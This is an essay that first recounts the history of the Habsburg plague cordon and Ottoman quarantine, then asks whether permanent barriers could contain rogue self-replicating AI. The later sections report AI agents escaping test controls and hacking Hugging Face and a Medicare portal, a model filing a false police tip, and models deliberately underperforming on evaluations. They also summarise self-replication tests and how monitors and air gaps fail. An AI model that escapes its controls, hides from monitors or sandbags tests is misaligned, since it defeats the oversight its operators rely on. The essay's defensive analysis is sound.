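The first new barriers went up in the provinces next to the Habsburg border. The Treaty of Adrianople, which ended the Russo-Turkish war in 1829, allowed Wallachia and Moldavia to set up quarantines along the Danube, and they did so under Russian occupation. Serbia, now autonomous, created its own stations in the 1830s on its border with the provinces the sultan still governed directly.

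These three countries lay opposite more than half the cordon. A merchant travelling from Istanbul to Transylvania or Zemun now went through quarantine before he reached a Habsburg station. Only the stretch facing Bosnia still bordered land without quarantine.

The Ottoman government followed in 1838, and that May its official gazette published a religious defence of the new policy. According to the defence, nobody could prevent what God had decreed, but God had also provided the means of staying alive, so people should take precautions against disease just as they had to eat to avoid starving. Muhammad had told people to flee from lepers as they would from a lion. Since plague was contagious like leprosy, it was lawful to flee from it too, as long as one believed that it spread only with God's permission.

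*Plague-Contagion in Egypt, and Its Source*, a British medical review from 1845, summarised the gazette and treated fatalism as one of the great obstacles to reform in Turkey. Pešalj doubts that religion did much to delay quarantine. He cites Birsen Bulmuş, a historian of Ottoman quarantine, who points out that foreigners controlled Ottoman sea trade, so the state had less commercial reason to protect it. The gazette shows that the government expected religious objections and could answer them from Islamic tradition once it wanted quarantine.

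### Did these quarantines end the plague?

In 1842 a British consul named Sandison wrote that he could not recall plague ever declining so much throughout the Ottoman lands, even though the quarantines were still "imperfectly" regulated. According to the 1845 review, plague had killed 1,500 people a day in Istanbul in 1834 and again in 1836.

Part of the decline would probably have happened anyway, because governments tend to introduce quarantine after terrible epidemics, which tend to be followed by quieter years. But this explains a lull of a few years, not a permanent end. Ottoman Europe had plague in at least 41 years of the eighteenth century. If each year had independently carried a 41 percent risk, the chance of ten plague-free years in a row would have been about 1 in 200.

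There is also good evidence that isolation could protect people during an epidemic. Francesco Grassi, chief medical officer of the Egyptian naval hospital, reported that in Alexandria in 1834 a naval squadron of 16,000 men cut itself off from the shore and stayed healthy, while other ships in the same waters kept up contact and lost many men. The arsenal, which had 6,000 labourers and stood close to infected districts, had five or six sudden deaths but no clear case of plague. Another doctor counted 32,525 people in isolation during the epidemic and no proven cases among them.

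Rich families who shut themselves in may have stayed healthy because they had better houses and food, but that doesn't explain the sailors and labourers. Grassi was defending quarantine and may have chosen favourable examples, though the comparison between ships is hard to dismiss. It also suggests that people and their belongings spread the disease more than wild animals did. Alfani cites a tentative estimate, based on a seventeenth-century English outbreak, that about three-quarters of infections passed between people, which would include infection through their fleas and lice.

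After 1844, plague persisted until the 1890s in Kurdistan, south-western Arabia and Cyrenaica (now eastern Libya). These regions were remote from the Ottoman capital and hard to police, and Kurdistan lies next to the wild reservoir in western Iran. If wild rodents had been sustaining plague throughout the Balkans, shepherds and farmers should have kept catching it after 1840, however well the quarantines worked. Either the Balkans had no such reservoir, or it died out by coincidence at about the time quarantine began.

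Egypt's ports had quarantine earlier, yet it was the last of these countries to be free of plague. Grassi counted ten arrivals of plague at Alexandria by sea between 1831 and 1837. The port's quarantine station contained eight of them, and the other two got into the country. Guarding the port therefore helped, but it could not control infection already inland. In 1841 the authorities in Alexandria began separating every case as it appeared. By 1845 doctors were stationed in every district of Lower Egypt, with power to isolate families and pull down houses. Egypt's ruler, Mehemet Ali, told a British inspector that the country's plague was "our own fault" and that Egypt had to get rid of it.

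Quarantine and isolation were probably the main reason plague left the Balkans, Anatolia and Egypt, with perhaps a three in four chance. Plague disappeared around the time these measures were introduced, and it did so in regions with very different climates and rodents. The main alternative is that the bacterium became milder, and Spyrou and colleagues found that late strains had lost genes linked to virulence. But plague was still killing huge numbers of people in Istanbul in the 1830s, so a gradual weakening would have had to end very suddenly.

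### Cholera in 1831

By the time plague disappeared, many Europeans had already lost faith in cordons. In 1831 cholera reached the Habsburg lands from both Russia and the Balkans, and the quarantines and cordons failed to stop it. In *From the “Plague Front” to sanitary buffer states*, Promitzer regards this as the moment when trust in the system abruptly collapsed.

Cholera is an intestinal infection that spreads mainly through contaminated water. Many infected people have mild symptoms or none, so a surgeon looking at travellers from across a yard would have missed them. Much of the border also ran along the Danube and the Sava, and people on both banks drank from these rivers, so cholera could have crossed even if the guards had stopped every boat. At Pančevo, travellers in quarantine fetched water from the same river as the townspeople.

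The cordon's failure to stop cholera was therefore weak evidence about whether it worked against plague. But few people in 1831 could have distinguished the two cases, because nobody knew what caused either disease. A merchant in Pest would have seen the government close roads and post soldiers, and the epidemic arrive anyway.

Physicians had been arguing about contagion long before this. Baldwin, in *Contagion and the State in Europe*, describes two broad positions. Contagionists thought disease passed from person to person and wanted quarantines and cordons. Localists blamed conditions such as swamps, filth and overcrowding, and wanted drains and better houses. Doubts about whether plague and yellow fever were contagious had been growing since early in the century. Cholera greatly strengthened these doubts because it did not seem to spread by personal contact alone.

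The evidence available to doctors often fitted either view. The German physician Rudolf Virchow observed that a doctor who fell ill with typhus after visiting patients might have caught it from them or breathed the same bad air.

### The attack on quarantine

In 1846 a committee of the French Royal Academy of Medicine reported that plague could arise spontaneously in Egypt, Syria, Turkey and elsewhere, including the banks of the Danube. It blamed marshy ground, crowded and airless houses, damp heat, rotting matter, bad food and misery. If the committee was right, holding travellers at a border made little sense.

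The same British reviewer attacked this conclusion in 1847, in *Rapport à l'Académie Royale de Médecine sur la Peste et les Quarantaines*. He objected that many other countries had marshes, filth and hunger but no plague, so something more specific had to start it. Events had also contradicted the localists. Around 1840, a Vienna professor named Wirer had predicted that plague would continue in Turkey until the Turks drained their land and improved their farming, but it left the Balkans almost at once, even though the marshes remained.

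The reviewer mistakenly believed that plague now originated only in Egypt, where the Nile flooded shallow graves and the sun then drew poisonous vapours out of the soil. Grassi's records of ships bringing plague into Alexandria fit badly with that theory. An Egyptian official would have had as much reason to blame Istanbul as people in Istanbul had to blame Egypt. We would expect this if the infection was moving around a network.

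Most of those who believed in contagion also wanted shorter quarantines. Wirer thought three or four days was enough for travellers, though some goods might need longer. The reviewer put the longest incubation period at ten days. He proposed abolishing quarantine for places without plague and keeping fifteen days for ships from infected ports. In 1844 Johann Grohmann, a doctor who had worked through the 1813 plague in Bucharest, urged the Austrian government to shorten its quarantines. He claimed that heating goods to 50–60 degrees Réaumur (about 63–75°C) destroyed the contagion. That much heat would kill fleas if it reached the middle of the bale.

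Some evidence supported keeping strict rules for goods. An Armenian banker on the Bosphorus left his country house one July, after plague had broken out among his servants. He had two trunks of furs and shawls left closed so that the cleaners wouldn't damage them. When servants opened the trunks the following spring, two of the servants caught plague and died, although there was no plague in the area. The story is third-hand, and the servants may have caught it from something else in the house. But if it is true, leaving goods packed for three weeks, as the Habsburg stations might have done with a badly cleaned bale, gave no protection.

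Merchants could easily make quarantine look ridiculous. A ship sailing directly from Athens to Malta had to wait seven days, but one that stopped at an island for half an hour on the way could pick up a clean health certificate and enter without delay. The reviewer once visited an Ottoman official in Albania with several British officers and a guard, who was there to make sure that none of them touched an Albanian. Their host offered them his pipe straight from his mouth, and the guard let them all smoke it because the rules classed its amber mouthpiece as harmless.

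Promitzer points to industrial capitalism, growing world trade and faster shipping as pressures against quarantine. Three weeks in a warehouse was a modest addition to a long journey by cart, but a large one to a few days on a steamer. Yet faster travel strengthened the medical case for quarantine, because an infected passenger was more likely to arrive before falling ill. Free traders could safely ignore this risk only because so little plague was left to carry.

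Austria's position had changed a good deal since the 1780s, when Kaunitz worried that foreign governments would find its rules too lax. By the 1840s ships were entering Trieste with almost no quarantine, which drew trade away from Marseille and the Italian ports. Prince Metternich, the Austrian chancellor, supported a European congress to agree on uniform rules, but it never met. In 1845 the reviewer called Metternich's views enlightened and reported that the governments had disagreed over where to meet. Two years later the reviewer accused Metternich of delaying the congress to protect Trieste's advantage. The accusation is plausible, though the reviewer was impatient for reform.

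Grassi thought everyone had the order wrong, and that governments should wipe out plague in the east before dismantling the quarantine stations. He warned that plague would return to Europe if they relaxed the rules first. Events on the Habsburg land border mostly followed the sequence he wanted, as plague had disappeared from the Balkans more than a decade before the government gave up the cordon.

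### Why the cordon has several end dates

The Treaty of Paris, which ended the Crimean War in 1856, lifted permanent quarantines only on the Danube, down to the Black Sea, so it did not by itself abolish the stations in the Carpathians or on the Bosnian border. But once cotton could travel up the Danube without stopping, there was little reason to hold it for three weeks when it came by road. This is probably why Ingrao and Pešalj date the cordon's effective end to 1857.

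The guards belonged to the Military Frontier, so they left different provinces at different times as the government dissolved it. The Transylvanian Frontier was dissolved in 1851, before the treaty. In Croatia and Slavonia, the border soldiers stayed for another twenty years and still had smugglers to catch. The government began dismantling that part of the Frontier in 1871, the year Rothenberg's history of the cordon ends.

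The date 1881 refers to the transfer of the former Croatian and Slavonian Frontier from separate administration to the civil government of Croatia-Slavonia. Promitzer notes that the cordon had already gone when the Treaty of Berlin came into force in 1878. Serbia and Romania became independent under that treaty, and Austria-Hungary occupied Bosnia, so the old line no longer faced territory under Ottoman rule. The new Balkan states soon set up sanitary cordons against what remained of the Ottoman Empire.

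## Could a permanent barrier of this kind hold off rogue AI systems?

The Habsburg government couldn't get rid of plague in the Ottoman Empire, so it spent more than a century living next to it. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, suggested that people may one day have to live next to AI systems that nobody controls. They had been testing whether AI models could copy themselves from one device to another. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they concluded that people should make such copying harder but also prepare for a world in which these systems are "here to stay".

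A rogue AI population is a group of AI systems that run outside anyone's control and can obtain computing power and copy themselves, so the group survives the loss of any one copy. It would be a reservoir much as the Ottoman trading towns were for plague. By late November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that such a population existed. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026), Sourbut wrote that AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

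### What a rogue AI population would need

An AI system can copy itself only if it has its own weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so a rogue system would have to steal them to copy itself. But developers of many other models, called open-weight models, publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can take back the copies people have downloaded.

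The copies would also need somewhere to run. Discussing a prototype of AI-driven malware in *Import AI 432*, Clark (2025) noted that most computers had neither a model installed nor a chip powerful enough to run one. Large models need expensive chips, most of which are in data centres. A rogue system could rent these chips, which takes money and often an identity check, or break in and risk alerting the owner. People would shut down any copies they found, so the system would have to make new copies at least as fast as it lost old ones.

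Criminals already steal computing power to run AI models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes intruders who ran models on their victims' cloud accounts, sometimes adding more than $100,000 to the bill in a day. In one case, a network of hijacked machines sent millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before someone revoked the stolen credentials. A rogue AI that operated this way would depend on a model someone else was running rather than its own copy of the weights, so it would stop when the owner cut off its access.

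METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, worked through the whole scenario in November 2024 in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It suggested that capable agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could earn money from email scams, buy chips through shell companies and hide in many small clusters of machines, and it found no decisive barrier to this. The argument was about future agents, and METR did not claim that any agent of the time could do it.

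The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts published in February 2026, took a similar view. It describes a scenario in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it warns that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible. The report found that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving at working alone and on long tasks, according to Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026). It predates most of the year's incidents and the two most informative tests of self-copying.

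### How well can AI systems copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, copying them onto new machines, and staying there. Its test, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks. The first five models tested posed no credible threat. They could rent cloud machines, write programs that spread themselves, and steal weights protected by simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In the third quarter of 2025, newer models were still best at getting money and computing power and weaker at the later steps. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try unprompted.

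In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, tested the whole sequence. Its agents had to break into a remote computer, install the software, copy the weights across and start a working replica, which then attacked the next computer. Within a year the success rate of the best models had risen from 6 to 81 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. Their scores therefore measure skill at hacking and installation, but not at stealing their own weights.

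Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of equally weak targets. In it, one model produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, equivalent to doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as an upper limit. The researchers had told the agents to replicate, told them which machines to attack, and planted security flaws in those machines. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would be very easy to notice.

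In October, Anthropic tested whether a rogue model could avoid well-guarded machines and run on cheap household devices instead, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. An open-weight model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) set up the software needed to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also spread a model with 26 billion parameters across fifteen Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If a break-in took 100,000 tokens of planning and commands, the boxes would need about three days to produce them.

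GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, spread a small model across all eight machines of a simulated network in four trials out of five, and across seven in the other. It got in through a port that the researchers had deliberately left open. But GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, too much for the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and was not copying itself. No other open-weight model in the test, including those small enough to fit on the devices, could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

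Anthropic estimated that small models could close this gap by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic sells closed models and the danger it described comes from open ones. But its published results include failures that count against its own warning, so the results are easier to trust than the forecast.

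### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its unreleased models could hack. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. It later called the break-in an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said the models had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

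Other cases were quieter. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for medical statistics got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and bypassed the barriers that should have stopped it. On 18 July one of Anthropic's Claude models, which was supposed to be testing web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Both companies found out only in late September, according to *AI извън контрол*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

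These agents reached outside systems but are not known to have persisted there. An infected traveller who slipped across the Sava and died before infecting anyone breached the cordon but did not create a new reservoir of plague. The July agents likewise depended on computers that OpenAI owned and could switch off. A panel of scientists advising the United Nations defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI arguably met that definition for several days in July, but a rogue AI population would also have to survive after its makers noticed it and switched off their computers.

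Criminals came somewhat closer to a lasting system. Google's analysts found an exposed server where a group of AI agents compared popular web programs before and after each security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not installed it. The agents did this without a person approving each step, but a person had set up the system, chosen its purpose and supplied the access keys for the models. Whoever issued those keys could cancel them.

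### Comparing the conditions

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the Habsburg cordon and defences against rogue AI, so no specialist in either field has tested the argument below. It rests on eight conditions that helped the cordon work.

| Condition | On the Habsburg border | Closest equivalent in computer networks | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A border that can be drawn | A surveyed line, mostly along rivers and mountains | The edge of one organisation's network | For single networks, not for countries |
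| Few crossings | Eighteen stations | Gateways that check traffic | Only where little has to cross |
| A delay longer than the threat stays hidden | Three weeks, against about one | Holding programs and files before use | Not reliably |
| An intruder that does not adapt | Plague never looked for a gap | None | No |
| Tolerable cost | Unpaid border soldiers | Automatic checks and lost convenience | For the most important systems |
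| Reliable intelligence | Travellers, envoys and paid informants | Activity records and shared reports of attacks | Partly |
| A second line inside | Inner cordons | Divided networks and quick shutdowns | Probably, if it is fast enough |
| Cooperation beyond the line | Ottoman governors, and later Ottoman quarantine | Device makers, cloud companies and foreign police | Partly |

### Where would the line run?

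National borders would be almost useless against rogue AI systems. In one of Palisade's runs, an agent moved between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India as easily as between machines in the same region. The devices most open to attack are in ordinary homes everywhere, so there is no single infected region to put behind a cordon.

A barrier would have to run around the systems worth protecting. It would resemble the naval squadron that cut itself off from the shore at Alexandria in 1834 more than the Habsburg border. A hospital or a power company can do something similar with an air gap, keeping its most important computers disconnected from any outside network. But Sourbut points out that even air gaps sometimes fail if attackers are ingenious or have help. A technician can carry malware across one on an infected memory stick, much as a healthy-looking merchant could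 carry fleas past a checkpoint.

Companies that develop AI would also need a barrier to contain their own systems, because the July agents started inside OpenAI. The Habsburgs could assume that the danger came from outside, since they weren't producing plague themselves.

One inward-facing measure, a cap on how much data can leave the machines that store a model, looks quite promising because model weights are large. With a cap of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about a thousand days to copy out a one-terabyte model. A nine-billion-parameter model can be compressed to roughly five gigabytes, so stealing it would take only about five days. The cap would therefore best protect the largest models, which are also the most dangerous to lose. It would not contain models that their developers have already published.

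### What could cross it?

In the 1750s the surgeon at Pančevo saw about 315 travellers a year. A busy company's gateway handles more messages than that every second, too many for anyone to question each sender about where they came from. Automatic filters can check every message, but they look mainly for signs of known attacks.

The Habsburg rules for goods are a better model than the rules for people. Officials let iron through and held cotton, and an engineer can likewise set a gateway to accept temperature readings in a fixed format and refuse programs. A power station might need to do little more than send out figures on how much electricity it was producing and receive a few simple commands, much as people at the border markets traded without contact.

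An ordinary office couldn't work this way, because it depends on emails, documents and web pages. These can be dangerous even when they contain no program, since a well-written email can persuade an employee to hand over a password. Someone can also hide instructions in text to mislead an AI assistant that reads it, a trick called prompt injection. In a network full of AI assistants, almost any text could carry an attack, much as cotton was thought to carry plague.

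### How long would the quarantine have to be?

Quarantine worked against plague because infected travellers fell ill within a predictable period that they could not extend. But a programmer can write a program that does nothing for a year, and an AI system might behave well for as long as it detected that people were watching. Intelligibberish describes a test in which some models deliberately did badly when told that a high score on a dangerous skill could lead to restrictions.

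The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long trouble can go unnoticed. OpenAI spotted the unusual activity eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip, and OpenAI took more than three months to find the Medicare intrusion. The shortest Habsburg quarantine was three times the longest normal incubation period of plague. A company that wanted the same margin would have to hold new software for about ten months, three times the longest of these delays.

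That figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because the delays depended mostly on how carefully the companies checked their records. Nothing suggests that the agents were hiding, and better monitoring might have found them within hours. But the figure is also too optimistic, because a system that was trying to hide might never show itself during a test.

A short delay can still be useful against unintelligent threats. If a company waits two weeks before installing a new program, someone else may find any malware in it first. But the same delay applies to urgent repairs, and systems like the one Google found use each published repair as a guide to attacking those who haven't installed it. The Habsburgs never faced this problem, because holding a bale of cotton at Zemun did not make anyone in Vienna more vulnerable to plague.

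### An intruder that looks for the gap

The cordon was thinly guarded in healthy times, but plague could cross between the posts only if a person, a rat or a bale happened to carry it through. Nothing about the disease made a crossing more likely where the guard was weakest. Smugglers did look for weak points, but most of them weren't infected, and those who were did not know it.

A rogue AI would spread like an infection and look for ways past the barrier like a smuggler. Palisade's AI agents did not know each machine's flaws in advance and had to work out a way in. Google's analysts saw criminals using AI tools that changed tactics depending on how the target responded.

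The number of attempts matters as much as their quality. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of getting through a barrier, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 18 percent for twenty attempts, 63 percent for a hundred and over 99 percent for five hundred. An AI system could make five hundred attempts in an afternoon, while the cordon may have faced about twenty infected arrivals in a bad year, though nobody knows the true number.

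The assumption of independence understates what both sides can do. Defenders can close a hole after the first failed attempt and block the machine it came from, and attackers also learn from failure. Google's analysts found that current tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave plenty of traces, which helps the defenders for now, but the analysts expect later tools to be harder to notice.

### Who would pay?

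The Habsburg line was affordable because border soldiers guarded it without pay. Computers can do most of the guarding on a network, so a barrier there needs far fewer people, and its main drawback is that it delays or blocks useful traffic. A water company can probably accept that for the machines that control its pumps, but a university whose researchers share data around the world couldn't accept it for all their work.

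Cutting off the whole internet would cost far more. Vermeer, in a 2025 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, considered it as one of three ways to fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. The others were nuclear explosions at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, and specialised AI tools to hunt down the rogue system. He considered only measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), none of the three was reliable, and each could itself cause catastrophic damage.

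When the Bosnian border closed in 1763, people in Lika went hungry because they depended on Bosnian grain. Hospitals, banks and food suppliers now depend about as heavily on networks, so cutting connections to stop a rogue AI could cause similar harm on a larger scale. If governments expect to cut connections in an emergency, they should decide beforehand which traffic must continue and build an equivalent of the cordon's markets, where people traded without contact.

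RAND's conclusions apply less to permanent barriers around particular systems, because Vermeer was looking for an emergency weapon and left out more local measures. The cordon was also a local measure, since the Habsburgs never used it to fight plague in Istanbul.

### Would anyone know in time?

Habsburg officials relied on informants who were sometimes wrong or had a stake in what they reported. Security teams today have better evidence, since computers can record every connection they make and companies regularly publish what they find. But somebody has to look at the records, and the Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for over three months even though it involved OpenAI's own agent.

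False alarms are also still a problem. In November 2026 Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority all suffered serious disruptions. The Secretary of Homeland Security repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be behind them, though he said he was 98 percent sure they weren't cyberattacks. Investigators traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. A month earlier, after the release of fixes for two flaws in PHP (a programming language that many websites run on), hundreds of supposed attack programs that did not work appeared online, and security specialists had to check each one.

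Identifying who is responsible for an AI attack may be harder than detecting it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found that they had to establish reliably who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Habsburg officials who received news of plague from Bosnia never had to consider whether a foreign government had caused the outbreak.

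Good intelligence would matter more against rogue AI than it did against plague, because quarantine could catch plague cases that informants missed, and defenders have no reliable equivalent for software.

### Catching what gets through

The inner cordons at Vukovar are probably the most useful part of the Habsburg system to copy. The equivalent for a computer network is segmentation, dividing the network into parts so that an intruder in one cannot freely enter the others. Security teams can also cancel stolen passwords, disconnect a suspicious machine and reinstall its software from a clean copy. These measures work even when nobody knows how the intruder got in, just as Michael Gellei could close off the quarter of Brdo without knowing that fleas spread plague.

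Speed is the main difficulty. Gellei found plague about twenty days after it reached Vukovar, and he could still confine it because it spread slowly from house to house. The security team that took 24 hours to cut off a thief's stolen AI access was fast by comparison. But if copies doubled every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's simulator, a day would allow 27 doublings, producing far more copies than there are vulnerable machines. That rate is unrealistic outside a simulator, but even at a tenth of it, copies would spread faster than any committee could respond. The first isolation would therefore have to be automatic, and people would have to accept that it would sometimes cut off something harmless.

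Whether a population can last depends on how long each copy survives. If a copy makes *b* new copies a day and lasts *d* days before someone removes it, the population grows only when *b* × *d* is greater than one. On a server whose owner finds intruders within a day, each copy must take over more than one new machine a day. On a television box that nobody examines for three years, each copy needs to take over only slightly more than one new machine in those three years.

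This makes neglected household devices the most likely reservoir. ChannelNews' *Google-Certified Android TV Boxes Hit By Malware As AI Worm Threat Emerges* reports that Google recently broke up a network of more than 1.3 million hijacked Android TV boxes. The malware came from the manufacturer, and it can still reinstall itself from a protected part of the device. If every fifteen of those boxes could together run one copy of a model, as Anthropic's did, the network would hold about 87,000 copies. Boxes in different homes would presumably work together even more slowly than fifteen in a laboratory, and many might not have enough memory. There is no sign that any AI system was using them.

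### Help from the other side

Ottoman governors shared a good deal of information with their Habsburg neighbours, argued over every closure, and mostly accepted the rules. The people on the far side of a network barrier are more numerous and have less reason to care. Someone whose television box is secretly running part of an AI model may notice only that films load slowly. The box's manufacturer may have gone out of business, or may have installed the malware itself.

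Cooperation can still work well. Google and the police shut down the servers that controlled the TV boxes, which cut the criminals off from their network even though the malware stayed on the boxes. But Anthropic argues that a self-copying model would have no central server to shut down. If so, the authorities would have to clean or disconnect the devices one by one, in every country that had them. Palisade's researchers expect copies scattered over several countries to be a legal nightmare for anyone trying to shut them down.

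The Ottoman quarantines of the 1830s and 1840s probably did more to end the need for the cordon than anything the Habsburgs did. The closest equivalent would be to make it harder for rogue AI to survive and spread outside the barrier. Device makers could stop selling equipment with open ports, cloud companies could check more carefully who rents their most powerful machines, and developers could guard the weights of models that can replicate. This would help even people who had no barrier. But plague survived in remote and poorly policed regions for another half-century after 1844, and there will probably always be some neglected computers where rogue AI could survive too.

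### The case for the comparison

Anthropic's researchers thought rogue AI might take the form of a "digital slime mold", spreading slowly across poorly protected machines. Of the possible forms, this most resembles plague in the Ottoman Empire. It would be hard to eradicate and always present somewhere, but weak in any one place. Fifteen television boxes that need three days to plan a break-in pose little threat to a well-run bank, as long as the bank constantly maintains its gateways and separate compartments.

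The cordon is evidence that such a barrier does not have to be perfect. Plague got past it several times after 1744, yet no epidemic reached Vienna. Each extra obstacle also lowers the number of new copies that each copy of a rogue AI can make. As with plague spreading from town to town, a small reduction may be enough to make the population shrink.

The Habsburgs did not need a correct theory of plague to quarantine against it. Defenders may likewise not need to know why an AI system misbehaves if they can limit which machines it reaches and how much data it moves. Permanent barriers around important networks would probably work against slow, weak copies of such a system running on household devices.

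### The case against it

The most important objection is that AI models improve quickly, whereas plague did not get better at crossing the Sava. The towers, stations and rules that worked in one decade still worked in the next, but the best AI models went from 6 to 81 percent on Palisade's test in a single year. A barrier that easily stops this year's models could be useless against models released two years later, and its owners might not find out until something got through.

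Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks AI models could spread on their own, but that nobody yet knows how likely this is. Her caution about the odds seems justified for any particular date. The more capable the system, the less it would resemble plague, which could not bribe border soldiers as smugglers did. Such a system might earn money, hire people who did not know whom they were working for, or persuade an employee to open the gateway.

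Defences are improving as well, partly because AI systems can find and repair security flaws before attackers use them. The balance between attack and defence could therefore stay roughly where it is. Unlike the cordon, however, these defences would work only as long as the defenders kept improving them. Vienna could leave its quarantine rules almost unchanged from 1770 to 1785 without the cordon becoming less effective against the disease, whereas a company that left its network defences unchanged for fifteen years would have little useful protection, even against ordinary criminals.
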